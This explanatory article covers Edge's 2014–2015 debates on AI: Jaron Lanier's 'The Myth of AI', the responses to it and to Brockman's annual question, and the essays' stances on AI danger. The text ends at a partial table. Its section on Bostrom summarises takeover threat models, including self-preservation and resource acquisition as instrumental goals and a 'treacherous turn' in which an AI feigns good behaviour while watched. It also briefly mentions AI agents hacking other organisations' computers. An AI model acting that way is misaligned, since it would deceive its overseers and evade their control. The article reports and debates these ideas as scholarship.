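# Edge's debates on artificial intelligence, 2014–2015: "The Myth of AI" and "What do you think about machines that think?"

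## What was Edge, and why did it take up artificial intelligence in late 2014?

Edge is a website, part magazine and part salon, that the literary agent John Brockman launched in the mid-1990s so that scientists and other thinkers could argue in front of the general public. On 14 November 2014 it published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, "The Myth of AI", and 18 people wrote replies. Two months later Brockman asked his whole circle "What do you think about machines that think?" and published 186 answers. The two exchanges record the views of a large and very mixed group of well-known people on artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular on whether it could become dangerous, just as that question was spreading from a few small institutes to the newspapers.

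### From the Reality Club to Edge

Edge grew out of the Reality Club, an informal discussion group that Brockman ran from 1981 to 1996. By Edge's account, members met in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts, investment banks and museums, where they presented their work and expected the others to challenge it. The discussions were "rigorous and sometimes impolite (but not ad hominem)". The motto came from Brockman's friend James Lee Byars, a conceptual artist, who thought the quickest way to reach the limits of human knowledge was to shut the most sophisticated minds in one room and have them ask each other their own questions. In 1971 Byars tried this by telephoning the 100 people he had listed as the most brilliant in the world, and 70 hung up on him. In 1996, or 1997 according to Nieman Reports, Brockman moved the club online, where its name survived as the heading for comment threads.

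Brockman also had a theory about who should take part. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow had complained in 1959 that literary people and scientists formed two cultures that no longer understood each other, and in 1963 he predicted a third culture in which they would talk to each other again. Brockman's *The Emerging Third Culture* (1991) borrowed the phrase but changed its meaning. His third culture consists of scientists who write directly for the public, bypassing journalists and professors, and so take over the role of the traditional intellectual. Christianity Today's *Immodest Ambitions* (1995) criticized the tone of the book that Brockman made out of the essay, comparing its opening sentence to the announcement of a hostile takeover.

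AI was part of this from early on. The 1991 essay lists it, along with neural nets and expert systems, among the scientific subjects that newspapers had been covering heavily. In his introduction to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman recalls that the writers Pamela McCorduck and Isaac Asimov were already talking about AI at the group's first meetings, which he dates there to 1980.

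Edge ran its discussions in two formats. The first was a feature with comments, such as Lanier's talk. Lanier stopped by to see Brockman during a weekend in San Francisco and talked for an hour without interruption. Edge published the video and the text, and Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words "on, but not limited to, Lanier's piece".

The other format was the annual question. Every January from 1998 to 2018, Brockman put one question to the whole circle and published the answers together, usually with a book to follow. The first round used Byars's old idea, and Brockman (1998) dedicated the round to him in *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?*, the year after he died. Brockman ended the series because he had run out of questions after twenty years, according to Long Now's *Edge Question 02018* (2018). The 2015 round came to 131,500 words, or about 700 per answer. Respondents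 had a theme but no text to answer, so a reader has to compare the essays to find where they disagree.

Neither format was a scientific journal, and Edge describes the ideas it prints as speculative. Brockman looked for contributors whose creative work had "expanded our notion of who and what we are", a criterion that doesn't show whether someone knows how a machine-learning system works. The debates are good evidence of what prominent people thought and why, but on technical questions each essay is about as reliable as its argument.

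### What put the subject on the table

In his introduction to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Brockman called the fear of clever machines "hardly new territory" and named two forerunners, both of whom treated thinking machines as one danger among several. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine Wired in 2000. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, because the products of all three, unlike bombs, might one day copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. The Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees put civilisation's odds of lasting the century at no better than even in his book *Our Final Hour*, which Brockman dates to 2004 though it came out in 2003.

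In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford and the founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which asks what happens once machines surpass people in general intelligence and whether they would save or destroy us. The book is dense and rather abstract, and much of its press coverage that August came about through Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. At the start of the month he recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints a second message, in which he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

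Musk had invested in the technology he was warning about. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had put $40 million into Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, and that he told the broadcaster CNBC in June that he wanted to "keep an eye" on the field. On 24 October, answering a question from the audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". He said he was coming round to some regulatory oversight, perhaps international, and compared AI researchers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned.

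On 1 May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking had already published an opinion piece in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was prompted by a new Johnny Depp film, and it is more careful than the headlines about Hawking suggest. The four argued that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a human brain. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would just promise to leave the lights on, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on these issues.

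Hawking's best-known remark came in a BBC interview aired on 2 December, after Lanier's talk and before the annual question. He said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) reports his reason, which was that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution holds humans back. Brockman quoted the line when he posed his question in January, the same month that AI researchers published an open letter on making the technology safe and beneficial.

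The warnings found a larger audience because the technology was advancing. Hawking and his co-authors pointed to self-driving cars, the computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri. Researchers were more impressed by deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units to find patterns in data without hand-written rules. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered such a network in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. It missed the right label in its five guesses about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the next-best team. That gap led much of the field to turn to deep learning within a couple of years. At the end of 2013 the London company DeepMind described a network that learned to play seven Atari video games from only the screen image and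 the score, and beat an expert human player at three of them. Google bought the company weeks later, for £400 million according to *Elon Musk claims robots could kill us all in FIVE YEARS* (2014).

Musk also cited DeepMind as evidence when he commented on Edge. Lanier had come to Brockman thinking about the news reports on Musk and Hawking, and soon after the talk went online, a comment under Musk's name appeared below it. The comment, which Business Insider's *Elon Musk* reprints, described progress in general AI as "at a pace close to exponential" and claimed that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could not appreciate this. It put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The comment then disappeared. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* explains that Musk had meant it to stay private. Edge's list of 18 commentators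 does not include him.

### The terms of the quarrel

Both exchanges use a small set of terms, many of them Bostrom's. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A machine that outdid the best physicists, novelists and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats the world champion does not, because it can only play chess. *Human-level AI* is a lower standard, met by a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

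An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. One example is the risk of an asteroid strike that kills everyone. The risk of a war that kills tens of millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild does not meet this definition.

The *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would set off rapid, self-reinforcing improvement. The mathematician Irving Good proposed it in 1965, and Hawking and his co-authors cite him for it. If a program became slightly better at writing AI software than the people who wrote it, it would write a successor that was better still, which would write a third, and human programmers would soon no longer be involved. The hypothesis depends on each round making the next one easier, or at least not much harder.

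A system's *objective*, or utility function, is the formal statement of what its makers built it to maximise. For a spam filter, it might be the share of junk messages kept out of the inbox. Musk used the spam filter as an example in October 2014. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quotes him on a self-improving machine whose "utility function is something that's detrimental to humanity". In Musk's story, the filter concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of humans. The story is silly, but it illustrates a real difficulty, which is that a formal objective leaves out whatever its author took for granted.

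The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, the thesis is that nearly every point on the graph is possible. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. It would be extremely good at counting them, and having that goal would not make it stupid.

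An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve many other goals. People need money, for example, whether they want to found a hospital or stage a coup. For a machine, the standard examples are staying switched on and gaining resources.

### Bostrom's argument in five steps

*Superintelligence* has more than 300 pages, many of them on side issues, but the argument that the Edge contributors accepted, attacked or caricatured is as follows.

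1. Machines can in principle reach human-level AI and then pass it. Brains are physical systems, several routes lead towards matching them (better software, or a detailed simulation of a brain), and nothing suggests that the human level is a natural ceiling.

2. The passage from human level to superintelligence could be fast. Bostrom writes the speed as a fraction: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power, meaning the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, divided by recalcitrance, meaning how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the machine itself supplies most of the design effort, the top of the fraction grows with each improvement, and unless the bottom grows as quickly the process accelerates. The leading project might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

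3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it. This is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom adds that a simple, pointless goal is easier to write into a machine than human happiness or justice, which nobody knows how to define in code.

4. Nearly any final goal supplies the same instrumental goals. A machine that wants to count sand, prove theorems or make paperclips does better if it survives, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes cleverer and acquires more matter and energy. People might try to switch it off, and they live among, and consist of, resources that it could use.

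5. Catastrophe is therefore the likely default unless somebody solves the problem of control beforehand. Watching how the system behaves while it is still weak may not help. A machine with hostile goals and enough insight would see that good behaviour is what gets it released, and would cooperate until it was strong enough not to need to. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

The argument depends more on the second step than it may seem to. If improvement comes slowly, many rival systems could exist at once and people would have time to notice failures and correct them, so Bostrom spends several chapters on the speed and shape of the transition. He gives no firm dates, and he concedes in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. His practical conclusion is modest compared with Musk's tweets. He says some very able people should start work on the control problem well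 before anyone needs the answer.

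## What did Jaron Lanier mean by calling AI a myth?

Lanier objected to the habit of thinking of AI as a creature, an assumption that precedes Bostrom's argument. He did not answer that argument step by step, and he never mentions Bostrom's book in his talk. Some technologists look forward to computers taking over, while the prospect horrifies others, including Hawking and Musk. Lanier thought both groups had accepted the same false picture, in which computers are turning into a superior kind of person.

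Lanier did not mean that the technology doesn't work or that nobody will ever build a humanlike machine. He thought such machines likely by about 2100, according to Utopia or Dystopia, a blog that discussed the talk that month. He was also an industry insider who helped to invent virtual reality, has worked at Microsoft since 2006, and was chief scientist of the company that Google bought to get into face recognition.

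### The techniques and the story about them

Lanier thinks the word "AI" covers two different things. One is a set of techniques, such as the pattern classification that lets a program recognise a face. He loves this work and wants more of it, and says it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. The other is a story in which these techniques lead to a new form of life, superior to people and dangerous to them. He calls this story a version of the Frankenstein myth. Because one word covers both, it is hard to criticise the story without seeming to attack the research.

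Lanier concludes from this that AI would probably threaten us less if it were real than it does as a fake, which is the boldest claim of the talk. He argues that people do harm by acting on their belief in AI, whether or not it ever exists. Most of the talk supports only the weaker claim that the belief does harm. To show that it does more harm than a real superintelligence would, he also has to show that a real one would add little danger, and his only support for that is a thought experiment about drones.

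Lanier also suspects that large technology companies benefit from technical culture's habit of treating algorithms as people. His talk begins with the United States Supreme Court, which had recently treated corporations as people for the purpose of political spending. Companies like Google and Amazon, he says, are essentially algorithms running in large computer centres, so they stood to gain from both ideas. He only suggests this parallel, and his later arguments don't depend on it.

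### Damage that needs no superintelligence

Lanier starts with the harm that the story does to AI researchers. When the field's promises fail, money drains out of it in what is called an "AI winter." Startups crash and careers end, more or less at random, depending on when people happened to enter the field. His examples of overpromising are offering a fully autonomous car instead of a partly autonomous one, and a machine that holds a whole conversation instead of a useful part of one. He admits that this is a common complaint. It is also the part of his argument that has held up worst. The field had gone through such cycles before 2014, but no winter has followed in the twelve years since, and the promises he picked were only premature. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and chatbots will converse about nearly anything.

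His argument about recommendation engines is more original. He says people learn as children to get along with others, so they tend to accept what a program tells them about what to read or whom to date. They also have nothing to compare its advice with. His example is Netflix, which had few films available for streaming at the time. He thought its recommendations mostly distracted viewers from the small selection, though he didn't blame the company, since its business is selling illusions. To get some comparison himself, he would erase his history on a site or keep several personas there.

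A recommendation engine infers what people like from what they choose, but they choose from what the engine has already put in front of them. Suppose a hundred listeners would be equally happy with either of two songs, and a music service happens to offer the first to sixty of them and the second to forty. Most people play what the service offers, so the logs show the first song well ahead. The service then offers it to more people, and the lead grows. After a few rounds the data seem to show a public preference that never existed. Lanier says that measuring taste properly would require an "observatory", a population that the engine's recommendations had never touched. Without one, the data only show which nudges work. He thought the result would be a rise of nonsense rather than of evil.

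Companies can partly measure how much their platforms influence users' choices by showing random items to a random sample of users and comparing their choices with everyone else's, a standard kind of experiment in the industry. The comparison is imperfect because people in the random sample have also spent years on these platforms, among friends who have done the same. Lanier is therefore right that no untouched baseline exists, but too quick to claim that there is no way to know how much of the data reflects manipulation.

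Previously, the example Lanier used most often was machine translation. For three decades researchers looked for a compact program that could use two dictionaries to translate one language into the other. The linguist Noam Chomsky had given them some reason to in the 1950s by making it plausible that language has a small, elegant core, but nobody could make such a program work. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching the phrases of a new document against a corpus, an enormous collection of translations that people had already made. The output was clumsy but readable, and Lanier thinks it is wonderful that anyone can now get a rough translation of a memo at once.

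Lanier objects to how the translation service is presented. Companies give such a service a name and a face, as Apple did with Siri, which hides the people whose work makes it possible. News and slang change daily, so the service has to keep collecting fresh examples from millions of translators, who don't know about it and get nothing for it, while their pay and prospects decline. Lanier rejects the usual reply, that nobody should have tried to save the makers of buggy whips when cars arrived, because drivers had no use for whips, whereas the translation service cannot run without translators. He saw the same thing happening to musicians, photographers and investigative journalists.

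Lanier also anticipates the reply that contributors get free services in return. He answers that these are informal benefits, which help only on the day people receive them. A musician who lives from gig to gig, for example, earns nothing in the week when a child is ill. Employment, savings and property exist because people get sick and old, and free services such as a translation app can't replace them.

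I would qualify this case in two ways, and both apply to everyone else as well as translators. Translators usually did earn a fee for the original job, but they don't get a share of the money that others make by reusing their work. The claim that the service still needs them is also factual, and could stop being true. Today's chatbots learn translation largely from general text, so they depend less on translators in particular and more on everybody who writes.

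Lanier's last example is neuroscience. He says scientists do not know how the brain represents most kinds of thought, and that computer people who talk as if they did confuse a generation of students. He calls this "premature mystery reduction". He sees the influence of this attitude in the Human Brain Project, a large publicly funded European programme, which he notes had upset some neuroscientists. To those who say that progress is exponential and full understanding must therefore come soon, he answers that you can't work out from acceleration when you will arrive if you don't know how far you have to go. That is a good argument, but it also means that nobody can be confident the distance is long. Bostrom could have accepted it, since he gave no firm dates.

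### A religion with a priesthood

Lanier argues that people who reject religion have rebuilt it out of computers. They expect a threshold, an end of days, after which a being with supreme power will run the world. They feel terror and awe towards it, and some hope to influence it. He also compares the economics of AI to those of religion. Rulers told labourers to build pyramids for a god, and the labour served an elite. In the digital economy, translators and everyone else supply data "for the AI", and the fortunes go to whoever owns the biggest computers. Lanier likes the believers, as he likes many rabbis and the Pope, and he counts himself among the people whom the new economy has made successful.

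Lanier had been making the comparison with religion for years. *Jaron Lanier* (Socrates, 2011) introduces an interview about his claim that the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence grows beyond our control, is a religion for geeks. The interviewer, who ran a website about the Singularity, disagreed.

The comparison is a weak argument against Bostrom. A forecast can resemble the Last Judgement and still be correct, as an astronomer's warning of an asteroid on course for the Earth could be. To discredit the forecast, Lanier would have to show that people believe it for religious reasons and not because of the evidence, and he only suggests this. The pyramid half of the comparison is much stronger, because anyone can check who contributes and who collects. That would remain a fair question even if a superintelligence arrived next year.

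### Teenagers, an algorithm and the same drones

Lanier also considers whether AI could destroy civilisation. He asks his listeners to imagine a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many that the authorities can't find them all, and people die at random. In the other, "some kind of big data scheme" takes over the printers and does the same. He asks whether it matters which of the two happens.

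Lanier thinks the danger comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, which here is the drone. It matters little whether teenagers, an AI or a purely random process sends it out. So he calls it a massive misdirection to attack the problem at the level of the algorithm, and adds that no algorithm was then good enough to run such a campaign. He says society will need rules and institutions to stop people from doing harm with cheap and deadly devices, but nobody in the tech world wants to face that, and they lose themselves in fantasies about AI instead.

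Luke Muehlhauser answered Lanier in one sentence of a footnote to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. At the time, he ran MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, such as hands, and not because of their superior intelligence.

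I think Muehlhauser's reply is right about where the thought experiment goes wrong, although he doesn't spell it out. Lanier stipulates that both operators have the same drones and do the same thing with them, so he has assumed his conclusion that the operator makes no difference. In a real campaign the operator decides how many drones there are, where they go and how well they avoid the police. Teenagers sleep, quarrel and get caught, and the police can threaten them or offer them a deal. In Lanier's second scenario the algorithm is also "taking over 3-D printors", so it is acquiring actuators that nobody gave it. That takes skill, and it is an example of the resource-gathering that worried Bostrom.

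Lanier had once described the connection himself. His Edge essay *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) summarised Bill Joy's fear that a lone madman might design an epidemic to kill one race. According to that summary, biotechnology would not be potent enough for this without cheap software to model and guide the biology.

Software can also do harm without moving anything physical. Muehlhauser's footnote mentions the automated trading programs that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital faster than any person could react, though he offers the case in answer to another commentator, Kevin Kelly. In 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers using only software. Lanier's point would cover these cases if a trading account or a network connection counted as an actuator, but then nearly every connected computer would be one. His advice to control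 actuators would become advice to control what programs can do, which is the approach he had called misdirected. The broader definition would also fit awkwardly with the rest of his talk, where the damage to translators and to people's judgement happens without any drones.

Part of Lanier's argument still holds. Restricting a cheap and deadly weapon helps against teenagers, terrorists and algorithms alike, and governments can start without settling any question about machine minds. John Markoff of The New York Times arrived at Brockman's just as Lanier was leaving, and days later his front-page article described the fear of bombs that can pick whom to kill. A treaty on such weapons could limit the hardware, the software that selects the targets, or both. Lanier gives a good reason to limit the hardware but no reason to leave out the software.

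Lanier's other claims don't depend on his argument about drones. His argument about recommendation engines requires only a feedback loop, the one about translators requires only that the data come from people, and the one about neuroscience requires only that we don't understand the brain. A reader could accept all five of Bostrom's steps and still agree with Lanier that translators should be paid. But his opening claim, that the myth is more dangerous than a real AI would be, does depend on the drone argument and fails with it.

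### The manifesto of 2000

Lanier had made most of these arguments fourteen years earlier in the manifesto, where he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the belief that patterns of information are the best way to understand everything, including people. He divided it into six beliefs. The last and most dramatic was that computers would soon overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020, and he noticed that many of his friends and colleagues believed some version of it.

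His main objection at that time was that software is bad. Hardware was doubling in speed every year and a half or so, but programs were getting slower and more bloated. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files. A far faster laptop now took all night, because it had many more files and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Software, he wrote, "breaks before it bends". He joked that a Windows crash would probably save us from the robots.

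He also argued against the idea of machines that rewrite themselves. In every example we know, he claimed, the layers of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs adapt to a new drug within years, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He said only that this *might* be an inherent trade-off, but he was less cautious in writing that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software that would get smart enough to design its successors. This part of the manifesto has aged worst, because AI systems now write large amounts of working code.

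The manifesto's lasting argument was about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing concluded that if the judge fails, we should credit the machine with intelligence. Lanier pointed out that the judge may have become stupider. He thought people were already lowering themselves like this every day, for example by taking out loans they didn't need to supply data to the programs that calculate credit ratings. He concluded that AI was better understood as a belief system than as a technology, which is also the thesis of his 2014 talk. The manifesto also claims that there is no difference between machine autonomy and "the abdication of human responsibility", an early version of his argument about drones.

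Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions Lanier was attacking, replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He agreed with at least one of Lanier's six objections, the one to people who say that subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter. Lanier's economic criticism came later. The Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, published in 2010, links the manifesto to Lanier's complaint that companies had turned the free, voluntary creativity of the early web into a commodity.

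### From "The Myth of AI" to "There Is No A.I."

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Lanier published "There Is No A.I." in The New Yorker. The following month he told UnHerd that large models like GPT are giant mash-ups of human expression, and that we can regard them as a new kind of social collaboration instead of an alien intelligence. He explained a chatbot's bizarre output as imitation of a soap opera or a piece of fan fiction. He would not sign that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it still treated the technology as an alien entity, which nobody knows how to regulate.

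Lanier's tone had changed since 2014, when he called AI "phony" and possibly a fraud. By 2023 he was calling his own view "equally valid" and recommending it on practical grounds, because it gives people more to do. In December 2025, on Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he went further, comparing the two views to an optical illusion in which you can see either the vases or the lamp. You can see ChatGPT as a thing in itself, or as something like Wikipedia with a lot of statistics added.

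He told the field's history there in the same terms. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics in the 1940s, thought of computers as a tangle of small devices that measure the world and each other, with people as part of the system. Marvin Minsky, who was Lanier's boss when Lanier was very young, belonged to a rival group that thought of the computer as a separate being and took up the name "artificial intelligence". Minsky and Seymour Papert then wrote a book on the mathematical limits of simple neural networks, which in Lanier's telling left the research without funding for decades. Today's AI consists mostly of neural networks, which now go by the name Minsky's group used. Lanier regrets that the group's philosophy came with the name.

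He adds that the two ways of thinking are mathematically equivalent. This is a large concession, because they must then predict the same behaviour from the same system, and the choice between them can only affect how people treat it. Lanier's view can help people trace where a behaviour came from, but it doesn't rule the behaviour out. A model that consists only of human writing and statistics might still break into a computer.

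His position on catastrophe also changed. In 2014 he called fear of the algorithm a distraction. Speaking to UnHerd, he said he was "not anti-doomist", and that we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code. The danger he described is that people believe too much in the software's intelligence and hand it decisions. He compared this to the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He said the software was probably useful in general, and the disaster came from how Boeing sold it, documented it and trained pilots to deal with it. The 737 Max is a better example than the drones, but it does not support his earlier claim that fear of the algorithm is a distraction. The tail surfaces that pushed the planes' noses down were ordinary parts. The danger came from a program that moved them at the wrong moment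 while the pilots did not understand what it was doing, so an engineer would have to fix the program as well as the manuals.

Since then Lanier has mostly repeated and extended his case. His website lists a 2025 piece in Nature on "the dangerous fantasies driving the quest for super-intelligent AI", and one in The New Yorker on AI lovers. *AI, Virtual Reality & Dawn of the New Everything* (Funk, 2025) quotes him as saying that we don't serve ourselves well by treating our own technology as "a new God", though he still praised useful kinds of AI, such as programs that find new proteins for medicine. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that AI is not an object out there that does things, according to the university's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026). On a podcast the next month, he proposed an approach to safety that borrows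 from multi-factor authentication, which requires two or more independent proofs of identity before letting someone log in, according to the summary in Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*.

### Who gets paid for the data?

Lanier calls his economic proposal "data dignity". If an AI produces something valuable, he thinks the people whose contributions mattered most to it should be paid. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes the mechanism he has in mind, a provenance calculation that estimates how much particular inputs influenced a result. The 2026 podcast contrasts this with universal basic income, which he considers unstable. He would rather people earn a living through new kinds of creative work that contribute to AI.

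The natural way to measure one person's influence on a model is to compare the model with a second one trained on everything except that person's work. This is impractical for millions of people, so any working system would have to estimate it. A worse problem is that removing one translator's work barely changes the model, so each translator's measured influence is close to zero. Removing all translators' work, however, may make the model much worse. Payments in proportion to individual influence would therefore add up to far less than the group's work is worth. A union or agency that bargained for a profession's entire output would avoid this, since the AI company would then have to consider losing all of it at once.

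Courts have ruled on the narrower question of whether copying a work to train a model infringes copyright. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), a federal judge in Delaware ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. In June, two judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence that the model hurt the market for their books, but he warned that such training would be illegal in many cases. All three are trial court decisions, which do not bind other judges.

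Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books later that year for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. That is a significant sum for authors, but it compensates them for how the company got the books. If Anthropic had bought a copy of each one, it would have owed the authors nothing more under Alsup's ruling. AI companies also pay for data voluntarily, and OpenAI has signed licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others.

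These deals come closer to what Lanier wants, because the material earns money for being useful, but they still leave out most of the people he was talking about in 2014. A licence pays whoever holds the rights, usually a publisher, and a writer's share depends on the contract. A translator who did the work for a client often holds no rights in it. According to TechCentral.ie, Lanier finds it rather funny that chatbots were trained on so much writing about data dignity that they can defend it fluently.

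## Who took part, and how did their views divide?

Of the 18 people who replied to Lanier in November, 16 are also on Edge's list of those who answered Brockman's annual question in January. The other two are Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, and Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer. Lanier isn't on the list either. The two exchanges are therefore not separate samples of opinion, and adding them together would count 16 people twice.

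### The two groups by profession

Only two of the 18 commentators were professional AI researchers. Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author, is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory until 2007. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, and Kai Krause, a designer of graphics software, had other backgrounds in computing, as did Myhrvold.

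The other commentators came from fields further from AI. Lee Smolin and Lawrence Krauss are physicists, George Church is a geneticist, and Stuart Kauffman is a theoretical biologist. Steven Pinker and Robert Provine studied mind and behaviour, and Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist. Pamela McCorduck, George Dyson, Kevin Kelly and Michael Shermer wrote about science and technology for general readers. Diamandis is an entrepreneur, and D. A. Wallach is a recording artist who also worked for Spotify. McCorduck, who had written a history of AI, was the only woman among the 18 commentators.

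The January group was ten times as large and just as mixed. Going by the short biographies on Edge, which the site has updated since 2015, it had more than 30 psychologists and neuroscientists and more than 20 physicists and astronomers. About 35 people worked in computing, broadly defined, and only some of them did AI research. The group also included philosophers, economists, biologists and many journalists, along with the musician Brian Eno, the playwright Richard Foreman, the novelist Douglas Coupland, a classicist, and the curator of the TED conferences.

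Hawking and Musk, whose warnings had prompted the question, did not answer it, although Hawking's three co-authors all did. The founders of DeepMind sent one joint essay, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, are not on the list of contributors. The answers therefore include little about what the people behind deep learning, which had caused most of the excitement, thought about its dangers.

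About 32 of the January respondents, or one in six, were women, judging by first names and biographies. The computing group had two, Marti Hearst and Ursula Martin. Edge's wider membership was similarly male, with men making up 80 per cent of the more than 900 contributors listed on its website when BuzzFeed News looked in 2019.

### Why the number of answers varies

Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives the number of responses as 182 at the start but links to "all 186" at the end. The lower figure may be an early count. Open Culture's *187 Big Thinkers Answer the Question* (2015) gives a total one higher than Edge's, and counting the names gives 192.

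The last two figures, 186 answers and 192 people, both come from the list under Edge's heading "186 Responses". The list has 187 entries, four of which are joint essays by nine people altogether, which makes 192 people. It is less clear why the heading gives one fewer than the list. Edge may have left out the entry by the artist and literary agent Katinka Matson, which is a picture and not an essay, or the one by the psychologist Tom Griffiths, who is missing from Edge's page of contributors. The difference is trivial, and this report uses Edge's figure for answers.

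### How people came to write

Brockman chose the respondents. Sheizaf Rafaeli, an Israeli internet researcher who wrote a newspaper column about the round, said he was delighted to be invited and had been told to keep his answer short, even shorter than the column. The physicist Freeman Dyson, George Dyson's father, sent three sentences. He doubted that thinking machines existed or soon would, and added that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the matter were irrelevant.

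The respondents also did not see one another's answers before submitting their own, according to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2015) in *2014-A Turning Point in AI and Robotics*. This kept them from copying each other or deferring to someone famous, but it also means that hardly anyone in the collection is replying to anyone else. For example, Pinker says that engineers will build in safeguards as they go, and another respondent says that safeguards may fail against a machine cleverer than the engineers, but neither had read the other's answer.

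The respondents did share Brockman's preamble, which probably affected what they wrote. After Hawking's warning, Brockman asked whether machines would want civil rights, whether they would have feelings, and what government they would choose for us. A psychologist who wrote about feelings might never mention extinction, and we could not infer from that how likely she thought it was.

### Sorting the computer professionals

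The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who had also responded, wrote at the time in a column reprinted on Edge that the answers ranged "from the skeptical to the apocalyptic". Gizmodo noted "a good number of AI naysayers". A notice for the German edition, translated on Edge, called the assessments equally pessimistic and optimistic.

MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* excerpts 32 essays, which it describes as the argumentative ones by computer scientists and software engineers. The list includes people who build learning systems, but also Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books, and Brian Christian, an author, so 32 is only a rough count of that group.

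MIRI was also a party to the debate. Three of the 32 authors, Omohundro, Russell and Jaan Tallinn, were its advisers, and a fourth, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was on its research staff. It picked passages about the motives of machines and about how things might turn out, and it warned that none of them was meant to sum up a whole essay. The sorting below is this reference's own reading of MIRI's list, and another reader would move some of the names. It uses four classes:

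- **Serious danger.** The author treats loss of control over AI, or human extinction through it, as a danger that people should prepare for.
- **Danger rejected.** The author thinks that this danger is unreal or remote, either because such machines are not coming or because they would be harmless.
- **Another danger first.** The author puts some different harm from AI ahead of loss of control. An author who laughs at the idea of a machine takeover and then describes a worse problem belongs here.
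- **No position.** The author takes no side on loss of control and puts no other danger ahead of it.

The reading is based on the complete text of six essays and, for the other 26, on the passages that MIRI chose. The six are by Thomas Dietterich, Daniel Hillis, Bruce Schneier, the DeepMind founders, Brooks (2015, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*) and Norvig (2015, *Ask Not Can Machines Think*).

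| Position | Essays | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger | 7 | Joshua Bongard, Thomas Dietterich, Daniel Hillis, Omohundro, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
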